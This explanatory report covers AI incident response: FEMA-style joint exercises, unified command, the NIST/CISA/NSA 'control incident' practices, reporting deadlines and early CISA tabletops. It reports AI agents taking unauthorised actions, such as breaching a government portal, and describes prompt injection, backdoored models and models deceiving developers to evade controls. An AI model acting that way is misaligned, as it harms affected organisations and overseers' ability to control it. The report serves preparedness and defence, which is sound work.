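# Joint exercises and shared command posts for responding to AI incidents

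## What AI incidents, exercises and command posts are

In 2026 an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools and little supervision) breached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that pays out Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI, which was training or testing the agent, notified Australia 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. Neither organization could have handled the breach alone, because OpenAI had the agent's records and the means to stop it, while Services Australia had the portal's logs and a duty to the people who use it.

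Emergency services know this problem from floods, fires and chemical spills, where many organisations each have part of what the response needs and none has authority over the rest. They rehearse together in joint exercises to find the flaws in their plans before an emergency. During a real emergency, they direct the response from shared command posts and operations centres, under rules agreed beforehand about who can give orders to whom. US agencies and AI companies have started to use joint exercises too. The vocabulary comes from cybersecurity and emergency management, and even basic terms such as "incident" have different meanings in the two fields.

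### AI incidents

An AI incident is an event in which the working, failure or misuse of an AI system causes harm or comes close to it. The term is wide. It takes in the criminal who has a chatbot write his phishing mail, the hospital program that ranks patients in the wrong order, and the agent that leaves its test environment. One scenario in the slides for In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) has no attacker and no runaway agent at all: a data scientist finds bias in a tool for spotting faked videos, at a moment when grave geopolitical consequences hang on whether one video is real. (In-Q-Tel invests in technology on behalf of US intelligence agencies.)

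Cybersecurity specialists tend to start from a narrower definition. When CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, gathered AI experts for an exercise, it counted only events that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, or of other systems and information tied to it, and that disrupt the system badly enough to need intervention, SecurityWeek reported. These are the standard tests of information security: secrets stay secret, data stay correct and the service stays up. The definition leaves out many other problems. A model can send the police a false tip, as one of Anthropic's did in Philadelphia in July 2026, without compromising any of the three.

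NIST, the institute that writes US technical standards, is considering a new version of its main incident-response guide, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may do harm. The terminology is still unsettled. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on the subject in May 2026, where they discussed consistent terms for classifying incidents, among other topics.

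### Control incidents and near-misses

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, mainly the labs that develop the most capable AI models. The practices centre on what the agencies call an "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order now requires US agencies to use in place of "AI" in official documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

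The National Law Review and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* give the definition in nearly identical words. One or more agents must take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed those measures "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight". The word "implicit" widens the definition a lot. If a lab tells an agent to look for flaws in one server and the agent moves on to a stranger's server, the agent has breached a limit even if nobody wrote that limit down.

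According to the National Law Review's summary, a near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident, although the risk of one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

The agencies contrast the new term with the definition of a cybersecurity incident in US law. A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or the information on it, while the source of a control incident is the AI system. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network. A control incident can also have little to do with computer security. The agencies' examples include agents that move physical machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authority.

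Most hard cases will depend on whether the agent's action was "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. For example, a fraudster might hide a line of text in an invoice sent to a company whose AI agent pays its bills. If the agent reads the line as an order and wires him the money, the agencies treat the payment as instructed, so it is not a control incident. This trick is called prompt injection. The agencies also treat the misbehavior of a backdoored model, one that somebody has secretly built to misbehave on cue, as instructed. It would be a control incident if the agent wired the same sum because it had worked out that doing so would finish its task sooner.

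A co-founder of the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar, calls this exclusion a blind spot. He has a commercial interest in victims' security, but his point holds for anyone planning a joint response. A hospital whose prescription system an agent has just scrambled needs paper charts and a telephone number at the lab, whether or not an outsider planted the instruction. It probably won't know whether one did until someone at the lab has read the agent's logs. The exclusion does make sense for the agencies' purpose. They want labs to report why an agent departed from its task, and they would learn little about that from an agent that followed a fraudster's orders. The fraud remains an ordinary cybersecurity incident, with whatever reporting duties apply. "Control incident" is therefore a useful category for learning and reporting, but a shared response that waited for that classification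 would start too late. The wider term, "AI incident", is a better trigger.

Researchers call the most severe control incidents "loss of control". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), uses the phrase for situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. A control incident can also be much smaller, such as a single unauthorised payment by one agent.

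### Seven kinds of exercise

The standard American scheme for rehearsing emergencies is the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)'s *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). It covers seven kinds of exercise, four based on discussion (seminar, workshop, tabletop, game) and three based on action (drill, functional, full-scale). The last column below is partly inference from what each format leaves out.

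| Exercise | What people do | What it can test | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Listen to presentations on plans, powers and procedures | Very little; it gives everyone the same starting knowledge | Whether anyone can use the plan |
| Workshop | Write or revise a plan, procedure or mutual aid agreement | Whether the organisations can agree on a text | Whether the text works |
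| Tabletop | Talk through a scenario with a facilitator, without blame | Whether plans fit together and people understand their roles | Speed, stamina, working equipment |
| Game | Make decisions in teams, under rules, and face the consequences | Strategies, "what if" questions, the decisions that matter most | Whether anyone could carry the decisions out |
| Drill | Perform one task, usually within one organisation | A single function, against a set standard | The links to other organisations |
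| Functional | Run command and coordination in real time while events in the field are simulated | Management, information flow and joint decisions under pressure | The movement of people and equipment |
| Full-scale | Deploy real people and equipment from many organisations | Whether the whole response works together | Usually surprise, since so many players must agree on a date |

FEMA recommends exercises that grow more complex over several years, each building on the one before, but says the progression need not be linear. A city that has just bought new alarm equipment, for example, can go straight to a drill.

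The main difference between exercises is whether participants discuss their actions or carry them out. In a tabletop, a lab's representative can say that her company would shut the agent down within ten minutes. In a drill, she has to find the colleague who holds the credentials, at whatever hour it is, and the drill tests whether the shutdown happens in that time. A tabletop gathers what people believe they would do, which is poor evidence of how they would perform. It is still useful because two organisations often hold beliefs that cannot both be true, such as each expecting the other to warn the hospitals, and a tabletop can reveal the conflict in an afternoon.

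FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* explains that the designers of a game can script the consequences of each decision in advance or settle them during play. This suits AI scenarios because a simulated agent that reacts to what the players try is harder to plan around than a fixed story. The functional exercise also looks like a good fit. It leaves out the movement of fire engines and stretchers, but much of the response to an AI incident happens at keyboards and on the telephone, at least until hospitals have to divert patients.

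Organisers can also run a no-notice drill, in which participants carry out one or more response tasks without knowing beforehand when they will be called. Unlike a scheduled exercise, this tests whether the right people can be reached without warning on an ordinary weeknight.

### One exercise from start to finish

FEMA illustrates its doctrine with a hazardous material spill in an imaginary Central City. This example is enough to show how the parts fit together.

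Planners start by setting objectives based on the priorities of the organisations' senior leaders. Each objective should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In FEMA's sample, city staff must show that they can receive a report of a spill, write a public alert and send it over the city's notification system within 15 minutes of first hearing about the spill. An evaluator can time this more easily than a vague objective such as "improve communication between agencies", which has no clear end point. For an AI incident, planners might ask the lab to reach the duty manager of every affected hospital within 15 minutes of detecting the fault.

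After setting the objectives, the planners choose a scenario that forces players to attempt them. The planning team may hold up to five formal meetings, from a first one on concept and objectives to a final check. Its members normally don't play, since they know what is coming. Each organisation can sign an "extent of play" agreement that fixes how far it will take part. Controllers in a simulation cell stand in for absent organisations by telephoning, emailing and radioing the players. This is a drawback for AI exercises, because if the lab declines to take part, the others have to rehearse with a controller's guess at what the lab would do.

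The team then writes the master scenario events list, the timed script of the exercise. Each entry gives the scenario time, the sender, the recipient, the message, the response the planners expect and the objective it serves. For example, when the spill starts at 09:00, a caller playing a member of the public reports an overturned tanker. This is an inject, a piece of scenario information that controllers give to players at a set moment to force a decision. The list also records expected actions, such as a public alert by 09:15. If no alert has gone out by 09:20, the controllers can give the players a second chance to meet the objective by releasing a contingency inject, in which a caller playing a reporter asks why residents can smell something and have heard nothing. If the players act sooner than the planners expected, the controllers note the time and let the exercise continue.

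In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator takes the place of the controllers, presents the scenario and keeps the discussion on the objectives. Evaluators observe both kinds of exercise and preferably know the work they are evaluating. Their guide lists critical tasks and targets. Each target combines a task, a quantity and a time limit, such as containing releases at a given number of sites within a given number of hours.

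As soon as play ends, the players hold what Americans call a hotwash, a short discussion of what went well and badly while memories are fresh. Controllers and evaluators meet separately for a debrief. The evaluators then compare what happened with what the plans called for, first rebuilding the sequence of events and then looking for the root cause of each failure. For example, if an alert went out after 31 minutes, the timeline might show that the draft sat in an inbox for 20 of them, and the root cause might be that only one official could approve it and she had no deputy. FEMA's *HSEEP Information Sheet* (2020) reports that the 2020 revision added these analysis techniques and extended the test of specific, measurable, time-bound wording to the corrections that follow an exercise.

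The findings go into an after-action report, which sets out strengths, weaknesses and corrective actions. The organisations meet to agree on the report and give each correction an owner and a deadline. This is easy to do badly, as FEMA's own sample correction shows. In the sample, Central City will hold a seminar on the roles and powers of the organisations that respond to spills, to clear up confusion among them. Planning must be complete by 1 September 2020, but the invitation list, which is part of that planning, is not due until 15 September. The seminar itself has no date, and holding it would not show that the confusion had gone.

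FEMA asks organisations to track every correction until it is complete and to identify which ones need another exercise to prove they work. In the example, the city has to test again with a new spill, the newly appointed deputy on duty, and the same 15 minutes.

### Who commands, and from where

If a tanker really did overturn beside a river in Central City and leak ammonia, the first senior fire officer to arrive would take command under the Incident Command System, the standard American system for managing a response at the scene. An incident commander sets the objectives, approves the plan of action and directs everyone assigned to the incident, through sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance. The officer would direct the on-scene response from a place called the command post, which may be just a vehicle with radios parked upwind.

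The police are soon clearing streets, and the state environment agency has sent someone because ammonia is running into the river. Both have legal powers that the fire department lacks, so the three agencies form a unified command. Their commanders share one command post and agree on a single set of objectives: stop the leak, empty the nearest streets, and keep the river water out of the taps. Each agency keeps authority over its own people, so the fire commander cannot order the police to arrest anyone. To avoid three sets of tactical orders, the commanders choose one operations chief, who directs the crews within the plan that all three have approved.

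A few miles away, in a municipal building, the city opens its operations centre. Fire and police have liaison staff there, next to people from the health department, the hospitals, the bus company and the water utility. They pool information and find what the commanders at the scene need, such as twenty buses for the evacuation. They also deal with the consequences elsewhere, for example by warning the hospitals to expect patients with burned lungs. The centre usually leaves decisions about the work at the scene, such as which valve to close, to the command post.

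Then a factory catches fire across town, and both incidents need the county's only specialist decontamination team. Neither commander has the authority to decide which incident gets it, so the decision goes to a multi-agency coordination group of agency heads or deputies who can commit their organisations' money and staff. The group sets priorities between incidents and allocates scarce resources, but leaves tactics to the commanders.

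The company that owns the tanker also matters, because its chemist knows what is in the tank and how the valves work. The US national plan for oil and chemical spills includes the responsible company in the unified command, while the federal coordinator keeps the power to direct the response. BP, for example, was part of the unified command after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. A lab whose AI agent is doing damage is in much the same position. It built the agent and probably knows best how to shut it off, so there is a strong practical case for including it in the command. Including the lab gives no one new powers, though. A health agency in the same command can order the lab to stop a model only if a law or contract already allows it.

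The location of a command post is harder to carry over to AI incidents. If the agent's processes are running in one country and a hospital's records are failing in another, there may be no single scene where responders can set up a post. The lab's own security team would be the nearest thing to one, and the operations centre, which can be virtual, would have to handle more of the response.

According to the FEMA information sheet, in 2020 the agency stopped using the command system as the framework for planning exercises, to give organisations more freedom in how they staff the work. A lab can therefore help to plan a joint exercise without first reorganising its people into sections.

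British emergency services divide command into strategic, tactical and operational levels, long known as gold, silver and bronze, and direct work near the scene from a forward command post. A strategic coordinating group, often chaired by a senior police officer, brings together leaders of the responding organisations away from the scene, but it cannot give orders to their staff.

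## Response plans and reporting duties that link labs and agencies

Sharing a command post gives an agency no new power over a lab, so a joint response depends on existing laws and on what the lab agreed to beforehand. U.S. federal plans for AI incidents are voluntary. The binding duties on labs come from two states and the European Union, and most of them require a lab to report an incident to a regulator. They provide much less help to the hospital or company affected by the incident.

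NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three duties that people often confuse. It is a set of slides on the work of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large labs founded. Information sharing goes on continuously and in all directions, so that labs, researchers and governments can learn from one another. Incident reporting normally goes one way, from a company to an authority, within a set period after the event. The company's own teams and those affected by the incident carry out incident response in real time. The slides include a warning against "assuming reporting mandates substitute for response capability". For example, a lab could file a flawless report on day 15, after a hospital affected by the incident had already spent two weeks working from paper charts.

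### The CISA playbook

In January 2025 CISA published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with companies and other governments. The playbook is a voluntary guide to sharing information. CISA refined it through two tabletop exercises and calls it a living document.

CISA wrote the playbook for the collaborative's partners, including companies that build, supply or use AI. Other organisations can also report to CISA voluntarily. A hospital that uses an AI scheduling tool can therefore report an incident without waiting for the tool's maker to do so.

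The playbook's checklist for reports to CISA covers what happened, how the sender noticed it, which AI systems are affected, what technical traces the attacker left, and what the sender has done so far. Few senders will know all of this on the first day, but an incomplete report is still useful if it reaches CISA during the attack.

The sender also sets how widely a report may be shared by giving it a colour under the Traffic Light Protocol, a labelling scheme that security teams use worldwide. Red restricts the report to the individuals who receive it. Amber lets them pass it to those who need it in their own organisation and among its clients, green lets them share it with the wider security community, and clear lets them share it with anyone. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits over the threat information they share, exempts that information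 from freedom-of-information requests and limits how regulators can use it against them. The Act expired on 30 September 2025 and Congress then revived it for months at a time, so a lab's lawyers have to check whether it is in force each time the lab wants to share a report. It also protects only certain information, mainly technical signs of a threat and ways to defend against it, so a report about an AI agent that paid the wrong supplier on its own initiative might not qualify.

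When CISA receives a report, it can analyse it, remove the sender's name, pass it to other agencies and partner companies, warn likely victims and publish an advisory. CISA describes these as actions it "may take". A hospital cannot rely on them in its plans, because CISA has not committed to calling it within a set time.

The playbook is also limited by CISA's definition of an incident, which covers only security. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, explained that NIST's response guide, SP 800-61, shares this working definition, in which AI is the victim or target. Nelson also listed other roles AI can play, such as helping a criminal write more convincing phishing messages or helping a defender run a decoy system.

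### The ten practices of October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, covers incidents caused by AI and sets out ten voluntary practices for labs. The agencies ask labs to control what their agents can reach and to prepare staff (practices 1 and 2), to monitor the agents and protect that monitoring (3 and 4), and to keep evidence and shut down unwanted activity (5 and 6). They also ask labs to check containment before restarting (7), and then to deal with affected parties, government and the public (8 to 10).

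The technical advice is based on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses and misconfigurations. Labs should therefore give an agent only the access its task needs, route its network traffic through a monitored gateway and build ways to stop it quickly. They should also write a control policy that sets out how to respond to defined scenarios, and use software to enforce it automatically. This policy is the closest thing in the practices to a prepared response plan, and a hospital or regulator would gain a lot from seeing the parts that concern it.

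Under Practice 2.1, each lab should establish clear indicators, criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses. The agencies mention two factors, what the agent did and how badly it affected systems inside or outside the lab, but they don't supply a scale and list severity scores among the areas for future work. Until they publish a common scale, one lab's "level 3" could be another's "level 1", and a hospital's duty manager couldn't tell from either how serious an incident was. The federal government rates cyber incidents from 0 to 5 and counts those at level 3 or above as "significant". A joint plan could borrow this scale for now, but it grades the likely harm to such things as public health and the economy, so an agent that had escaped all its controls but done no damage yet would score low.

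In one sentence on drills, in Practice 2.2, the agencies ask labs to run drills and simulations that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting, but they don't specify the partners or the frequency. They do cite an item in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework that mentions exercises with suppliers and other third parties, so a lab that follows the reference would invite outsiders. Otherwise, a lab could hold every drill in-house and never find out whether its warning reaches a hospital at night.

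Practice 2.3 calls for labs to create a channel through which affected third parties can report a control incident or send information about one. Such a channel helps a hospital, for example, only if the hospital has the number before the incident and the person who answers at the lab can stop an agent.

According to the National Law Review, the agencies want labs to automatically shut down the affected runs once an incident starts, pause similar agents and keep the logs needed to reconstruct what each agent did. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, because it would be unwise to rely on the model under investigation.

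Practice 7 covers recovery and the after-action report. Before restarting, a lab should rebuild from versions it trusts, confirm that its monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and test whether the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. This is a much better correction than the seminar in FEMA's sample report, because a replay can show that the controls still don't work. The lab should also record who decided to restart and what risk they accepted. If the incident happened during training, the agencies add that the lab should not recover in a way that reinforces the behaviour or makes it harder to detect next time, a precaution that has no equivalent in a chemical spill.

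The replay tests the lab's controls but not what happened between the lab and the people it had to warn. A joint after-action report would cover that gap, but legal advice may make one harder to produce. Frances Green, the lawyer who wrote the National Law Review's summary, points out that the agencies don't address legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. She advises companies to prepare after-action reports under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. That makes sense for a lab expecting a lawsuit, but it also gives the lab a reason not to show the report to the hospital, since sharing a privileged document can end the privilege. The parties could agree beforehand to write two documents, a factual timeline for everyone and a legal analysis for the lab alone.

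The agencies ask for something close to that timeline. Under practice 8, a lab should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through on its way to another target, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders. Green's summary of the practice includes no deadline.

Under Practice 9, labs should first meet any legal reporting duties, including those to CISA and law enforcement. They can then voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why. According to The Vanguard USA, Practice 10 asks labs to tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

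Voluntary guidance can still have some legal and commercial effect. Green expects courts and others to use the practices as a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. If she is right, a lab that never ran a drill might have to justify that in court, even though no law required one.

### The organisations that the agents hit

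The October practices are mainly for labs, though the agencies say they may also apply to deployers, the organisations that use highly capable agents. The co-founder of the security company Mitiga, who objected in TechRadar to the exclusion of hijacked agents, also objects more broadly to this choice of audience. Four labs disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action by agents between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. He says none of those outside parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

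He also finds a gap in the monitoring advice. Practice 3.2 covers the model, the software around it, the machine it runs on and the network, but not the accounts, tokens and permissions an agent uses to act inside somebody else's systems. Under Practice 6.4, a lab should revoke the credentials it controls, so a victim has to find and revoke the rest itself. Stopping the agent's process doesn't help much if a token it obtained still gives access to the supplier's database.

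He proposes a parallel list of steps for potential victims. They should keep their own logs where no agent can alter them and verify any account an agent gives of its actions. They should keep those logs for longer than the typical 90 days, because some notices in 2026 took nearly that long or longer to arrive. They should write notification terms into contracts with AI vendors and make sure a lab can find the right person to call. They should report any intrusion as an intrusion to CISA, the police and their own sector.

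This is sound advice, but the objection is a little unfair to the agencies, which included notification, shared transcripts and an inbound channel specifically for outsiders. A victim can treat a break-in by an agent like any other and use the ordinary guidance for cyber incidents, but that guidance doesn't cover the lab's role. In a readiness check for companies, SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks whether their plans cover whom to call, what to request and what they owe their customers if a vendor's internal test breaches their systems. A contract can settle some of this for a vendor's customers. Services Australia had no such contract to rely on if the agent came from a lab whose test had nothing to do with the agency, as happened in several of these cases.

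The agencies have not replied directly. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST has said future phases may address the training and evaluation of agentic AI, but that again concerns the labs' side of the problem.

### What the NIST workshop found missing

NIST is also working on broader guidance, which might answer more of the objection. The White House's AI Action Plan gave it this task in July 2025. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at NIST's workshop on 14 May 2026, cites the plan's call for AI incident response to become part of existing doctrine and best practice in both the public and private sectors. NIST published the workshop's findings on 2 November as Internal Report 8621. Its notice, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026), describes the report as a foundation for future work. The report records participants' views and creates no duties.

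Many of the gaps they found concern the evidence and tools that responders need. According to ExecutiveGov, ordinary monitoring of networks and devices may miss a hidden instruction in a document or a change in a model's behaviour, so participants also wanted records of the agent's reasoning. Isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use several connected services. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because a model can respond differently to nearly identical conditions. This is a problem for practice 7, because even if a replay shows that a control would now block the recorded sequence of actions, the agent might choose another sequence next time.

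Participants also worried that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk. The report itself says that response cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete". A joint plan therefore needs a first containment step that is automatic, or at least one that a single person on duty can take. The operations centre would then spend its time on consequences, such as which hospitals will run short and who can lend them stock.

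The most important gap between organisations is in their contracts. Participants called for stronger terms on when vendors must notify customers of an incident and who is responsible for what. A hospital's AI tool may combine one company's model, another's cloud service and a reseller's software, and each company can believe that another will report an incident. Participants also recommended tabletop exercises on agent failures and common formats for incident reports.

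NIST plans to revise SP 800-61 in response, and may add the second part on misuse and malfunction described earlier. It will also look at its log-management guide, SP 800-92, and consider what technical evidence organisations should exchange. It plans a standing community of interest on incident management, which could hold workshops and tabletop exercises. Task Group 8, a working group of labs and evaluators, will discuss agent monitoring and containment.

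NIST lists clarifying the responsibilities of "model developers, deployers, and users" as an area for future work. That would help a hospital whose own AI tool fails. It is less clear that it would help an organisation affected by an AI agent it did not develop, deploy or use.

### Legal reporting clocks

Binding law sets firmer deadlines for labs, and the table lists the main AI-specific ones. "Frontier developer" is the American legal term for a company that trains the largest models, measured by the computing power used to train them.

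| Instrument | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (binding on frontier developers) | A "critical safety incident": injury or death from tampered or stolen model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | 1 January 2026 |
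| New York RAISE Act (binding on large frontier developers) | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours from determining that one occurred | An office within the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (binding on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk) | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
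| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (voluntary) | A serious incident in which the model is involved | First report in 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As for Article 55 | On signing, from August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (binding on providers of high-risk systems) | A serious incident with an established or likely link to the system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |

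The reporting duty in Article 55 of the EU AI Act is binding but sets no deadline in hours. The code of practice sets specific deadlines, and a lab that signs it can use it to show compliance. A lab that refuses to sign must still report without undue delay and persuade the Commission that it did. Article 73 applies later than the original Act specified because the EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

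California's SB 53 sends AI incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which already coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes and whose staff know how to open an operations centre. The office must also take reports from members of the public, such as a nurse or a supplier. It may pass reports to other state agencies and the federal government, but the law doesn't require it to warn hospitals.

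Federal law adds few reporting duties. In 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but the requirement takes effect only once CISA issues a rule. A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

The Frontier Model Forum slides caution against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis, and against sharing schemes that trigger reporting duties by accident. The forum's members have a stake in the length of these deadlines because they would have to meet them, but the concern about accidental triggers is valid. If an informal call to a hospital set off a legal reporting deadline, a lab's lawyers would want to approve the call. The concern about time for analysis is simpler to address. The EU code already lets signatories send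 a short first report and fuller ones later, and other regulators could do the same.

### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose a company makes intravenous fluids at a plant in Belgium and ships them to hospitals there, in England and in New York State. It also delivers to patients' homes in England and holds those patients' names and addresses. On Monday 1 March 2027, at 09:00 New York time, a lab in California discovers that an agent in an internal test broke into the company's systems overnight and cancelled the week's deliveries. The lab sells the same model in Europe and has signed the EU code. At 11:00 the lab finally reaches the company's head of security, who had not noticed anything.

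| Latest time (New York) | Report | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| No set hour | The lab tells the supplier what the agent did and shares a timeline | Voluntary, under the October practices |
| No set hour | The lab or the supplier informs CISA | Voluntary, under the playbook |
| Tuesday 11:00 | The supplier sends an early warning to Belgium's cybersecurity authority | Binding: 24 hours under the EU's NIS2 directive on network security |
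| Wednesday 09:00 | The lab sends its first report to the EU AI Office, if the disruption of critical infrastructure is serious and irreversible | Binding duty, with a deadline from the voluntary code |
| Thursday 11:00 | The supplier sends the Belgian authority a fuller notification | Binding: 72 hours under NIS2 |
| Thursday 11:00 | The supplier notifies the UK Information Commissioner's Office, if the breach of patients' data is likely to put them at risk | Binding: 72 hours where feasible |
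| Saturday 09:00 | The lab sends its first report to the AI Office, if the event counts as a serious cybersecurity breach and the Wednesday deadline did not apply | Binding duty, with a deadline from the voluntary code |

IBTimes UK's *What To Do After a Cyberattack* explains that British reporting deadlines run from when an organisation becomes aware of the breach. The supplier's deadlines therefore run from 11:00, when the lab calls. If the lab had waited a month to call and nobody at the supplier had noticed the breach, the deadlines would have started a month later.

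The table omits California and New York. Nobody is hurt on Monday and the model weights are safe, so the lab probably owes neither state a report. It would owe one if the agent had deceived the lab to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and had thereby shown a materially greater catastrophic risk. California's 24-hour rule doesn't create a separate duty, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents and also pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

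Then, at 14:00 on Wednesday, the lab learns that a patient in Albany has come to harm because the hospital ran out of fluid. If this counts as loss of control causing bodily injury, California law requires the lab to report it by 18 March. If other patients are in imminent danger, the lab has until 14:00 on Thursday to alert a suitable authority. New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the lab itself determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. If it decides that at once, its report is due by 14:00 on Saturday, but the report may come a week later if its lawyers spend a week arguing about whether the agent or the hospital's low stocks caused the injury.

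None of the reports the lab must file goes to a hospital. NIS2 requires the supplier, where appropriate, to tell its customers about an incident likely to affect its service, and the supplier's contracts may require more. But the lab knew two hours before the supplier did, and the hospitals could have used that time to start rationing fluid or call other suppliers. The lab's telephone call was only a voluntary practice. A joint plan could fix this with little effort by having the lab and the supplier agree on who warns the hospitals, and by when.

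### Who would lead

In the United States, the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016 divides the federal response to a cyber incident among three agencies. The Justice Department, through the FBI, leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security, through CISA, leads technical help to victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. The company under attack runs its own recovery. For a significant incident, the agencies form a unified coordination group, which can include the companies involved and resembles the unified command at a chemical spill.

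When hospitals run short, the Department of Health and Human Services coordinates federal medical help to states that need it, under Emergency Support Function 8 of the national response system. New York's health department would deal with the hospitals from the start.

The two plans could run side by side, with liaison officers between them. But neither was written for a runaway agent, and neither gives any agency the job of getting a lab to stop one. The FBI's role fits an attacker with a motive and a location, but here the software belongs to a company that has reported the problem itself. CISA might be the natural first contact, judging by its role in cyber incidents, but nobody has assigned it the task.

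In the United Kingdom, the consequences of an emergency determine which government department leads the response. Ministers coordinate the other departments through COBR, the crisis committee that meets in the Cabinet Office. A shortage of fluids in English hospitals would probably fall to the Department of Health and Social Care, with the National Cyber Security Centre handling the technical side. The country has no AI-specific law that requires labs to report incidents. Its AI Security Institute tests models and would have useful expertise, but it has no power to give labs orders.

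Japan has focused more on guidance for organisations that operate AI systems. Japan AISI, the country's AI Safety Institute, offers a conceptual framework for extending organisations' existing incident response. It starts from the premise that "incidents are inevitable", so operators should improve detection and damage control as well as prevention. The institute finds that existing frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not deal adequately with decisions nobody can observe or abnormal behaviour nobody can control. A Japanese hospital might find this guidance more useful for its own systems than the American practices of October, although it is no more binding.

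China has the shortest binding reporting deadline of the four countries. Since November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure have had to report cybersecurity incidents above a set severity to their sector's authority and the police within one hour, and most other network operators have had four hours to tell the provincial internet regulator. The national emergency plan, revised in 2025, lists AI security among its concerns and puts Communist Party and government bodies in charge, with higher-level bodies leading the response to more severe events. It is clearer about who is in charge than the American plans are. But the one-hour rule applies to cybersecurity incidents, so it might not cover an AI model that gave a hospital wrong doses without any breach of the hospital's network.

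## Exercises and simulated crises held on AI incidents so far

US agencies and AI companies first rehearsed an AI incident together in June 2024, before most of the plans and reporting deadlines for AI existed. Useful public accounts exist for two American series: CISA's two tabletop exercises with technology companies, and games run by the research organisation RAND in which players act as the president's security advisers. AI companies also rehearse on their own but disclose very little. Almost all of these sessions are discussions, and each covers only the kind of incident its organisers chose.

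### CISA's first tabletop

CISA held the June 2024 exercise at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, and described it as the federal government's first tabletop with the private sector on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours on a simulated attack involving an AI system, working through how their organisations would share information and act together. Most of them must have spent most of the session listening, since four hours allows less than five minutes of speaking time per person, even before subtracting the opening and closing remarks by CISA's director and an FBI official.

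CISA named 13 of the companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reported that 15 took part, along with several international cyber agencies. At least four of the named companies, including HiddenLayer and Protect AI, specialise in securing AI systems. The named federal participants came from the FBI, the NSA, the Defense and Justice Departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. These were sensible choices for a security exercise, since nearly all of them build AI systems, defend them or investigate attacks. CISA's list includes no hospital, bank, water company or health agency, although it leaves out some of the participants.

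The clearest benefit was a better list of contacts. In Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, Clayton Romans, an associate director of CISA's partnership with industry, said the exercise helped CISA work out whom to call at each company after an AI incident, and helped the companies work out whom to call in government. Such a list could have helped in the earlier example of the fluid supplier, where the lab lost two hours before it reached the right person. But the list goes out of date as people change jobs.

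Kyle Wilhoit of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Axios that participants also discussed current threats and speculated about new ones. Such discussion is useful to the participants, but it is closer to a seminar than to a test of a plan. CISA did not yet have a finished playbook to test and was using the exercise to help write one.

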